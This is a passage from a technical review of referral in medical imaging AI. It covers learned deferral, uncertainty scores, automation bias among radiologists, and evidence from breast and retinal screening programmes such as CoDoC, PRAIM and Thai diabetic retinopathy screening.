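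A clinician's average accuracy over all patients is a poor guide to their accuracy on the referred cases. A clinician who misreads 50 of the 1,000 photographs is 95% accurate overall. But if all 50 are among the 200 that the model refers, the clinician is 75% accurate on those. The system then makes 90 errors, 50 by the clinician and 40 by the model, compared with 50 if the clinician had read every photograph.

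### Doctors also find the uncertain cases hard

Leibig and colleagues suggested in 2017 that some images may be harder than others for both the clinician and the model. Ayhan, Kühlewein and colleagues (2020) checked this with experienced physicians in *Expert-validated estimation of diagnostic uncertainty for deep neural networks*.

Their uncertainty score comes from test-time augmentation. The review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* describes a version that makes 128 altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and runs the network on all of them. The score is the interquartile range of the predicted probabilities, which is the width of their middle half. If the middle half of the probabilities for one eye runs from 0.35 to 0.60, the score is 0.25.

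Ayhan and colleagues found that the score was well calibrated and that the physicians also had difficulty with the photographs it marked as uncertain. This is good evidence that the score measures something real about the images. It is less encouraging for referral if the ophthalmologist can't resolve the ambiguity from the same photograph either, as with Image A. But a physician can find an image difficult and still read it correctly, so a clinic can't tell from this finding which row of the table applies.

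### Learned deferral

An uncertainty score depends only on the model, but the best choice of which patients to refer also depends on the clinician. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right about one patient and the clinician has a 55% chance, while for a second patient the model has a 90% chance and the clinician has a 98% chance. A rule based on uncertainty would refer the first patient, but it should refer the second, because the clinician is more likely than the model to be right about that patient.

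Learned deferral trains the referral rule on past cases, ideally including the clinician's own diagnoses. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim as the lowest total error, counting the model's errors on retained cases and the clinician's errors on referred ones. A hospital can also limit the share of cases referred or require similar error rates across patient groups. The method needs only the clinician's answer, so it can benefit from information that the clinician has but the model lacks, such as the patient's history.

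The simplest approach is to train a diagnostic model and then a second model that predicts when the clinician will be wrong. The system refers a case if the diagnostic model is more likely to be wrong than the clinician. Because the diagnostic model is trained first, it can't adapt to the clinician, for instance by concentrating on the images that clinicians often misread.

#### The extra "defer" class

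Another approach gives the network one more possible output, "defer", beside the diagnoses. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag introduced a loss for training such a network:

L = −ln p(y) − m ln p(defer)

Here y is the correct diagnosis, and m is 1 if the clinician diagnosed the case correctly and 0 if not. The probabilities of all the diagnoses and of "defer" add up to 1. The first term rewards the network for giving the correct diagnosis a high probability. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the clinician got right.

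Suppose that 70% of a group of very similar photographs show disease and that clinicians read 80% of them correctly. The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities for "diseased", "healthy" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 : 0.3 : 0.8, that is, 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" is the highest, so the photographs go to a clinician. If clinicians read only 60% correctly, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. "Diseased" is now the highest, so the network makes that diagnosis itself. In general, the network defers when the clinician is more likely to be right than the network is.

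Many datasets have no clinicians' answers apart from the correct labels. Researchers then replace m with a constant, so the network learns nothing about the clinician. With a constant of 0.8, the ideal network refers every case in which no diagnosis has a probability above 0.8, which is Chow's rule with a referral cost of 0.2. A clinic could apply that rule to an ordinary network's probabilities without training anything new.

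#### One stage or two

One-stage methods train diagnosis and referral together. Two-stage methods leave a finished diagnostic model unchanged and train only the part that selects cases for referral, so they also work with a commercial product that a hospital can't retrain.

Liu and colleagues built a two-stage system in which 50 networks each produce a probability. A small second network takes these probabilities and two measures of uncertainty, and outputs either a diagnosis or "defer". They compared the system with a one-stage network on chest X-rays showing pleural effusion, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct. To reach an F1 of 0.96 on the patients not referred, the two-stage system referred 36% of patients and the one-stage network 69%.

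On hospital records, the two-stage system also outperformed a simple threshold on uncertainty, raising F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 by referring 49% of patients. The threshold could refer at most 14% and reached only 0.73. But it used a coarse score based on how many of the 50 networks voted for each diagnosis. For 86% of patients the vote was unanimous, so the score was zero whether the networks gave a probability of 0.55 or 0.95. Entropy calculated from the averaged probability would have distinguished between these patients. The researchers also used the constant version of the loss, so their system couldn't learn where clinicians do better than the model.

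Training with real clinicians' answers is expensive, because every image needs both a reliable diagnosis and a separate reading by the clinician. It is also mathematically difficult. Mozannar and colleagues built a simple artificial problem in which one straight line could divide the cases between model and human, another could separate the diagnoses, and the two together made no errors. All the earlier methods they tested failed to find a good pair of lines. They proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can always find one, and they designed a new loss function that works better on problems of this kind.

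### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022) reports the largest test of learned deferral that uses clinicians' recorded decisions. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, most of them at Google and DeepMind, designed the system, CoDoC, to work with any finished diagnostic model. CoDoC needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis for each past case, but it never processes the image.

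For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician or the model does better. Suppose a mammography model clears every woman whose score lies in a certain range, and this range contains 5% of all women with cancer and 4% of all women without it. If radiologists would detect 60% of those cancers and wrongly recall 10% of the healthy women in the range, referring everyone in it to them raises sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lowers specificity by 0.4 points. A screening service that gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity would refer these women.

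Estimates like these are unreliable when the past cases include few cancers, because many different ranges fit the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the distributions of scores before comparing the clinician with the model. Compared with searching for the best thresholds directly, smoothing gave better results on new cases when the dataset was small and made almost no difference with large datasets.

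#### British mammograms

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, of whom 414 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, sometimes with a third opinion. Dvijotham and colleagues set up one version of CoDoC to refer women to a single reader and another to refer them to this full process. They adjusted each version to favour either sensitivity or specificity. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages, with false alarms rounded to the nearest ten.

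| System | Cancers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 260 | 1,830 |
| Double reading | 280 | 990 |
| AI alone | 269 | 1,550 |
| CoDoC with single reader, favouring sensitivity | 301 | 2,090 |
| CoDoC with single reader, favouring specificity | 267 | 890 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring sensitivity | 294 | 1,250 |
| CoDoC with double reading, favouring specificity | 283 | 790 |

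The last row is the strongest result. CoDoC detected about as many cancers as double reading, with about 200 fewer false alarms, and reduced the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. (The paper's abstract puts the reduction in false alarms at 25%, but the specificities in its results imply about 20%.)

Dvijotham and colleagues also overstate their results when they write that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. That version, shown in the fifth row of the table, produced fewer false alarms than double reading but also detected 13 fewer cancers.

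These figures include the clinicians' real mistakes. The first reader missed 37% of the cancers, though some of them probably weren't visible on the mammogram. A study that treated every referred case as solved would have counted many of these women as correctly diagnosed.

#### When the clinician adds nothing

With a different mammography model, from New York University, CoDoC also matched the single reader's sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and removed about half of the readings. But the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so a single missed cancer changes the sensitivity by more than three points.

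In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved the results of three of five commercial products, but not the other two. The products had read chest X-rays from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka to decide who needed a laboratory test. For the three that improved, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points at similar sensitivity, with a radiologist reading roughly one X-ray in three or four.

The researchers tested whether a better rule could have helped those two by allowing up to ten separate referral ranges and fitting them directly to the test data, which gives the rule an unfair advantage. Results still barely improved. Both products were already clearly better than the radiologists, and their confidence scores didn't identify cases where the radiologists would have done better. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it introduces referral.

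#### A new population and new readers

Dvijotham and colleagues also applied the British study's mammography model to women at an American community screening centre, where it performed worse. Of 174 cancers, the AI alone detected 84, a single radiologist 87 and CoDoC 99. CoDoC's sensitivity was 6.9 percentage points higher than the radiologist's, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13.2. Its specificity was similar to the radiologist's, and it needed about half as many readings.

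Before this test, the researchers refitted the referral rule on 8,783 mammograms from the same population, including 139 with cancer. They report that even 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. The result supports refitting the rule after a distribution shift when a hospital has local cases with known outcomes. It doesn't show how the British rule would have worked in America without refitting.

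CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every British radiologist whose decisions hadn't been used to fit it, so a hospital may not need a separate rule for each reader. Although it had no information about age, it also referred women over 70 more often, and the AI had lower specificity than the readers for these women. CoDoC recovered much of the lost specificity in this group but did not outperform the readers.

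### Learned deferral and uncertainty scores compared

CoDoC bases its decisions on a single confidence score. Networks that learn from the image itself when to defer could in principle do better, but *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) found them less reliable than uncertainty scores.

They used 101,442 retinal photographs from a glaucoma screening competition and set aside 10% for testing. Only about 3% of the photographs show glaucoma, so they measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on the retained images. All seven methods use a ResNet-50. The table gives each method's performance without referral.

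| Method | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.852 | 49% | 98% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 71% | 85% |
| Learned deferral, one-stage | 0.836 | 64% | 85% |
| MC dropout | 0.827 | 65% | 89% |
| Learned deferral, two-stage | 0.818 | 44% | 98% |
| Single network (softmax) | 0.810 | 53% | 94% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.799 | 39% | 96% |

On familiar photographs, both learned methods improved at first as they referred more cases, but one got worse beyond a referral rate of about 15% and the other beyond about 40%. Balanced accuracy kept rising with SWAG, the variational network and the softmax score, but fell steadily with MC dropout.

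The researchers then added blur or noise to the test photographs. Blur changed little. With noise, only SWAG and the variational network still worked properly, and SWAG was the best overall. The two-stage learned method got worse at every referral rate under noise, because it mostly referred images it would have classified correctly. MC dropout was again the worst of the uncertainty methods.

MC dropout's poor results may come from the way Wundram and Baumgartner set it up. They used dropout only near the network's output, so the repeated predictions for a photograph all started from the same features. Leibig's group used dropout after every convolutional layer. Wundram and Baumgartner also scored uncertainty as the variance of ten predictions, which measures only how much the predictions disagree.

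#### Practical problems with both approaches

Learned deferral was difficult to adjust. Each referral rate required training a new network, and a small change in the penalty for deferring could change the rate a lot. On the altered photographs, lowering the penalty sometimes reduced the number of referrals. A clinic that wanted to refer 20% of its patients might have to train many networks to find one that referred that share.

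Uncertainty thresholds were sensitive too. The variational network's scores were so small that a change in the fourth or fifth decimal place could matter. But this is easier to solve, because a clinic can set the threshold by rank on its validation images.

The two-stage method had also learned the shortcut of referring mainly photographs with glaucoma, whether or not it would have diagnosed them correctly. This lowers balanced accuracy on the retained images, but it may do less harm in a clinic, where patients with suspected glaucoma need to see an ophthalmologist anyway. Counting the glaucoma cases left among the retained patients would be a fairer test.

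#### What the comparison leaves out

Neither learned method used clinicians' diagnoses, and both applied a fixed penalty for deferral, so they couldn't learn which cases an ophthalmologist would read better than the model. The study therefore doesn't test the main advantage of learned deferral. The two-stage method used the constant version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, whose ideal solution is a threshold on the model's probabilities. This means the study compares two ways of reaching much the same rule, and thresholding the probabilities directly was more dependable.

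Blur and noise are also milder than a real change of equipment. Wundram and Baumgartner tested the models on photographs from Chákṣu, a collection taken with a camera absent from the training data. No model classified them well enough to be usable, so the researchers didn't test referral on them. SWAG's advantage has therefore been shown only for artificial changes to images from one collection.

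### Learned deferral with real readers

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested learned deferral with radiologists' own readings. Its main dataset, Collab-CXR, has only 324 chest X-rays, but up to ten radiologists read each one, with and without help from an AI model. The researchers combined these readings to represent one typical radiologist, because different radiologists had read different X-rays. Across 14 findings, the AI was 92.0% accurate, the radiologist 91.9%, and the radiologist with AI help 92.3%.

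With the usual choice between the AI and the unaided radiologist, learned deferral reached an accuracy of 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Sun and colleagues suspect the dataset was too small for the system to learn when to defer. When they added a third option, in which the radiologist also sees the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system sent 38% of cases to the radiologist.

The researchers repeated the test on two larger collections, where they had real unaided readings but simulated the AI's answers and the readings with AI help.

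| Dataset | Best of AI, radiologist and radiologist with AI | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collab-CXR | 92.3% | 92.0% | 97.5% |
| CheXpert | 91.0% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| VinDr-CXR | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The two-option form helped on every dataset except the real one. The simulation created errors by changing correct answers at random, at a rate that depended on the finding. But in practice, an X-ray that is hard for the AI is often hard for the radiologist too.

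The gain from the third option on Collab-CXR also needs confirmation. One version reached 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding, such as "fracture", so it could learn only which option to prefer for each of the 14 findings. For that to add five points, the three kinds of reading would have to differ greatly in accuracy on individual findings, even though their averages are within half a point of each other. Accuracy is also a poor measure of missed disease here, because most X-rays show only a few of the 14 findings.

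A simple loss worked better than the specialised losses developed for learned deferral, which reached at most 94.4% with three options. A hospital with a few hundred images has little reason to start with the more complicated method.

### How readers respond to the model's advice

CoDoC's results combine the model's scores with decisions that clinicians made without seeing those scores. In a working clinic, a clinician who receives a referred case may also see the model's diagnosis, which can change how they read the image.

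Clinicians may trust AI too much or too little, which Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini call misuse and disuse in *Calibrating Reliance*. Too much trust can lead to automation bias, in which people accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a 2023 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which radiologists saw wrong mammogram categories that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy dropped sharply, whatever their experience.

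More recently, Taib and colleagues used eye tracking to study how this happens, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. They had radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 of them, and on these the radiologists' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. With AI, the radiologists also fixed their eyes on fewer points per second, which suggests that they searched less thoroughly when the AI had not marked the cancer.

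False alarms from the AI did not have the same effect. On 14 mammograms where it wrongly marked something, specificity was 39% with AI and 21% without it. The radiologists were apparently willing to overrule a mark they could examine, but less likely to look for a cancer the AI hadn't marked. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the study, recommends considering the danger of missed cancers when setting the AI's thresholds. That would produce more marks, which take time to check. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none.

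The study deliberately included many AI errors, so its figures don't describe the overall effect of AI help. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports a study in which AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists concentrate on suspicious areas. But *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 370 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Losses were more likely in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the human.

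Automation bias matters more for referred cases because the model is wrong about them more often. In the example at the start of this section, the model misread 10% of all photographs but 30% of those it referred. Suppose 100 referred patients have the disease and the model missed it in 30. At the rates in Taib's study, clinicians would detect the disease in about 21 of those 30 without seeing the model's diagnosis, but in only 12 after seeing it. The model's correct diagnoses might help clinicians with the other 70 patients, so a clinic would need to measure both effects before deciding whether to show clinicians the model's diagnoses.

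#### Telling radiologists that the AI is unsure

A system can show the clinician how reliable the AI's diagnosis is instead of hiding the diagnosis. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammography study that Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented at the RSNA's 2026 conference. Their system sorts the AI's predictions into reliably positive, reliably negative and uncertain. Radiologists still read every mammogram, and the system advises them to rely on their own judgement when the prediction is uncertain.

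| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% | 94.6% |

The main text of Hall's article gives the sensitivity with three zones as 95%, but its summary gives 93%. Either figure would be a large improvement on standard AI.

The negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who have no cancer. Without AI, a third of the women whom the radiologists cleared had cancer, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than a screening programme would. If 1.6% of the women had cancer, as in CoDoC's British test, the same sensitivity would give a negative predictive value of about 99% even without AI, so the 28-point improvement doesn't apply to ordinary screening.

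Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between reading with and without AI, but a small study can easily miss a rise in false alarms. Some of the higher sensitivity may therefore come from radiologists calling more mammograms suspicious. Bahl says larger studies in varied screening populations are needed. These studies should report the three zones separately, since the overall figures can't show whether the warning about uncertain cases helped or the radiologists mainly benefited from firmer advice on the others.

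## Referral in breast and retinal screening programmes

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. About 97% of mammograms are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for mammography, so a system that safely cleared the obvious ones would save a lot of expert time. But the women have no symptoms, and a woman whose cancer the system clears may not have another mammogram for two or three years. (In these programmes, "recall" means inviting a woman back for further tests.)

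### Two thresholds on one score

Christian Leibig, first author of the 2017 retinal study, later worked on referral in mammography at Vara. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that scores each examination from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. The method uses neither a Bayesian network nor a separate measure of uncertainty. The AI clears examinations that score below a lower threshold and counts those above an upper one as suspicious. A radiologist decides those in between without seeing the AI's result.

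The researchers had 1,193,197 examinations from eight German screening sites. They used validation images to set the lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of normal examinations scored below it. The table shows simulated results for 82,851 examinations from two sites that had supplied no training images.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by AI |
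|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, set to save the most reading | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, set to detect the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than a radiologist, but the main referral setting did better than both. If 600 of 100,000 women had cancer, that setting would detect 539 of them, compared with 523 for one radiologist, and raise about 900 fewer false alarms. The last two rows use the same network with different thresholds, so a programme could choose the balance between reading time, missed cancers and false alarms.

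The comparison is with one radiologist, though, not a whole screening programme. The test included only cancers that at least one of the two original readers had flagged, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition. The other reader had already found the extra cancers that referral detected. The data did not include cancers that both readers missed, including those that cause symptoms before the next screening round (interval cancers). The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result. Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

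### A separate uncertainty score

The Dutch study *Estimating deep learning model uncertainty of breast lesion classification* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, 2024) tested scores closer to the Bayesian ones in earlier sections. The researchers ran a network repeatedly with random layers skipped, a variant of MC dropout, and compared the variance of its predictions with the entropy of their average as measures of uncertainty. At the same specificity as the radiologists, the network detected 92.1% of malignant regions. Among the half of regions with the lowest uncertainty, it detected 96.9% when regions were ranked by variance and 97.1% when ranked by entropy, so the choice of score made little difference.

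Their 2025 study turned this into a complete referral rule, as RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) explains. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. Otherwise the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. The researchers used 41,469 examinations from one screening unit in Utrecht, setting the thresholds for uncertainty and recall on half of the data and testing the rule on the other half.

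*AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* tested eight uncertainty scores, some of which used MC dropout. The best was the entropy of the average malignancy probability for the most suspicious region. The paper reports that scores needing less computation did at least as well as those needing more.

| | Double reading | Referral by uncertainty | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by radiologists | 100% | 61.9% | 0% |
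| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 | 52.8 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.6 | 6.6 | Similar |

(RSNA gives 6.7 detected cancers for double reading. The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* and AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* misprint the rates per 1,000 as percentages, which would mean recalling almost a quarter of all women.)

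The uncertainty score separated easy from hard examinations. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. At the same specificity as the radiologists, the AI had clearly lower sensitivity on the uncertain examinations but similar sensitivity on the certain ones (85.4% for the AI and 88.9% for the radiologists). Women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain results. Dense tissue can hide tumours from radiologists too, so they may also miss some cancers in these cases.

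The rule would have missed only one of the cancers that double reading had detected, an early one in a 52-year-old woman. The AI cleared her with low uncertainty, and the first radiologist also cleared her. The second flagged the mammogram, and a further reading settled the disagreement. Even so, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 5.5 to 7.7 per 1,000, and the data come from one unit with one make of machine.

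Measuring uncertainty may explain less of the saving than it seems. The researchers compared their rule with a simpler one, which let the AI clear low-scoring examinations and had to send the other 91.1% to radiologists to match double reading. But the simpler rule never let the AI recall a woman by itself, so it couldn't make up for missed cancers by detecting others. With two possible diagnoses, a limit on entropy works much like two thresholds on the average probability, and Leibig's group used something close to such thresholds. Comparing the rule with two thresholds on the ordinary malignancy score would show how much the uncertainty score adds.

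The rule may also be unacceptable to patients, because the AI would make 19% of all recall decisions without a radiologist. RSNA quotes Verboom as saying that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. Having a radiologist check the AI's recalls would add little work, since there would be between four and five per 1,000 women.

### PRAIM, a study in routine screening

The PRAIM study tested a version of Leibig's approach in the German screening programme. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report on 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, of whom they analysed 461,818. The 119 participating radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's software. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one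 of its two readers used it.

The software has two models, one tuned to clear normal examinations and the other to detect cancer. Each gives a score, and a fixed threshold on that score determines what the radiologist sees. Neither model estimates Bayesian uncertainty.

| AI result | Share of the AI group | What the radiologist sees | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 59.4% | A "normal" tag before reading | 16 seconds |
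| Unclassified | 39.1% | No AI result | 30 seconds |
| Suspicious (the "safety net") | 1.5% | A warning, but only after calling the examination unsuspicious | 99 seconds |

Radiologists still read every examination, unlike in the simulations, so the AI decided no cases alone. Its clearest contribution was the safety net. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers in the AI group.

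#### How much the result depends on adjustment

The main adjusted result is 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The raw figures differ considerably from these.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
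| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment was necessary because the study did not assign women to the two groups at random. The "normal" tag appeared in the worklist before a radiologist opened an examination. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for suspicious cases, and this moved cancers into the control group. Radiologists also differed in how often they used the AI and how often they recalled women.

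Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis plan to give more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the AI's result and the pair of readers. In a simulation, this was the only method they tried that removed the bias and could still detect a real effect. In a test with a placebo in place of the AI, the groups then showed almost no difference (0.8%).

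These checks make a real benefit likely, and the 204 cancers found through the safety net are direct evidence for it. But the finding that recalls didn't increase depends entirely on the adjustment, since the raw recall rate was 16% higher with AI. A randomised trial would not have needed such a large adjustment.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, but the 95% interval is consistent with no change. Whether the AI prevents later cancers or adds unnecessary treatment will depend on how many interval cancers appear over the following two to three years.

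### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that it had received European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. The company says no other breast AI has been certified to do this. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, and at least one radiologist must still read every examination that the AI does not clear.

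The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* objects that PRAIM, which Vara presents as an important part of its evidence, tested a different use of the AI. In PRAIM, the AI supported two radiologists who read every mammogram, whereas the certified version replaces both radiologists for some women.

Eisemann and colleagues reanalysed their data as if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal, which would have cut reading by 56.7%. The adjusted detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate was 15% lower. The AI had tagged as normal 45 (1.6%) of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists detected. In a programme with 100,000 women, about 10 cancers would be missed this way, while the safety net would lead to roughly 80 additional detections at the rate seen in the AI group.

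The simulation addresses only part of the objection, because it counts a missed cancer only if a radiologist detected it, and the "normal" tag may have made detection less likely. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists detected 25 cancers in 107,164 in the control group, where they didn't use the AI, but only 20 in 154,891 in the AI group. At the control group's rate, there would have been about 36. These numbers are small, and the two groups had different readers, but automation bias would produce such a gap. If it did cause the gap, the 1.6% is too low. Follow-up data on interval cancers in the tagged group would give a better estimate.

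*TRUST* (2026), a paper on certifying AI systems that dismiss mammograms, summarises the randomised Swedish MASAI trial. AI support cut reading by 44%, and the interval cancer rate was no worse than with double reading. But the AI assigned each examination to one or two radiologists, so a human read every one. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a retrospective Norwegian study in which only high-scoring examinations would go to a radiologist. That would cut reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected.

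Vara doesn't expect programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, since national guidelines have to permit it first. Now that the product is certified, the people who write those guidelines can assess it, and they could require a trial in which the AI actually works alone.

### Monitoring a site and returning to full reading

Vara attributes the certification largely to ATMON, a monitoring system that runs alongside the AI. For each site, ATMON sets the thresholds and tracks changes in the mammography machines, technical faults, recall rates and cancer detection rates. If these move outside set limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read every examination. Vara's announcement doesn't include the limits or how quickly the system would detect a problem.

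A trial in London shows why each site needs its own thresholds. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites without letting it affect patients. The AI acts as an additional reader and doesn't refer uncertain cases. It recommends recall if its score is above a threshold, which the researchers had set using mammograms from 2016.

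In the first two weeks, the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It ranked cases as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98 on both the old and the new data, so only the threshold was wrong. After the researchers raised it, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The problem had already appeared in their earlier retrospective test, where the AI recalled 10.9% of women instead of 6.3% on a newer model of scanner from the same manufacturer.

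This problem was easy to notice because it produced too many recalls, but a rise in missed cancers takes much longer to detect. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers. If the detection rate fell by a quarter, the site would find nine a month, which is well within normal variation (a standard deviation of about 3.5). The fall would be clear over a year, when the site would find about 112 cancers instead of 149. Kelly and colleagues also found that recall and detection rates varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to see.

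The share of examinations that the AI tags as normal reacts faster. At the same site, a fall from 57% to 52% would reduce the number of tagged examinations from 1,140 to 1,040 a month, a drop of more than four standard deviations. But this share can also change because younger women join the programme, and it can stay constant while the AI misses more cancers.

Clearing examinations without a radiologist makes monitoring harder still, because it removes the readings that would have revealed the AI's errors. Checking a random sample would help little. Radiologists in PRAIM detected one cancer per about 5,800 examinations tagged as normal. If radiologists at the site above read 5% of its cleared examinations, or about 57 a month, they would expect to find one missed cancer in eight years. Pooling results across sites and linking them to cancer registries would work better, but interval cancers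 can take two years to appear.

### Retinal screening and photographs too poor to grade

AI began making diagnoses without a doctor earlier in eye screening than in breast screening. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy in primary care, in 2018, and a second product, EyeArt, in 2020. In its main trial of 900 patients, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for disease beyond the mild grade, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. If the photograph is of adequate quality, IDx-DR tells the patient either to see an eye specialist or to come back in a year, and it has no third result for an uncertain diagnosis.

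These devices do have a kind of referral based on image quality. If the software can't grade a photograph, someone has to take another one or examine the patient. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how this works in practice by observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used a Google system.

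Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses normally sent photographs to a specialist and could wait up to 10 weeks for an answer, whereas Google's AI could in principle give one within 10 minutes. But the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a fixed standard, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

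Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people without a car or paid time off. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and they sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit it. Slow internet caused further delays. One nurse described screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a morning.

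The quality rule protected patients from unreliable diagnoses, but it made some of them travel to a specialist unnecessarily. If 10% of patients had referable disease and image quality were unrelated to disease, 18 of every 20 patients referred because of a poor photograph would have no referable disease. As with other blurred images, the remedy is a better photograph, and improving the lighting or trying again is easier than any change to the model. Google's researchers also considered training nurses to use their judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect images.

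The later study *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* measured the whole process for 7,651 patients in the Thai national programme. Of these, 31.5% had to see a specialist because of retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight or an ungradable photograph. The AI was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatens sight. Specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the AI's negative results went unchecked. Even so, Google's *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* (2025) announced about a million free screenings in Thailand over 10 years.

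### Detecting a shift across many patients

A detector that checks one image at a time can reject a spoiled photograph, but it can't identify a change in the patient population. Suppose 10% of the validation images came from patients with other eye diseases, and a new clinic sees only such patients. Each of the clinic's photographs resembles some of the validation images, so none is out-of-distribution. The clinic can detect the shift only by examining many photographs together.

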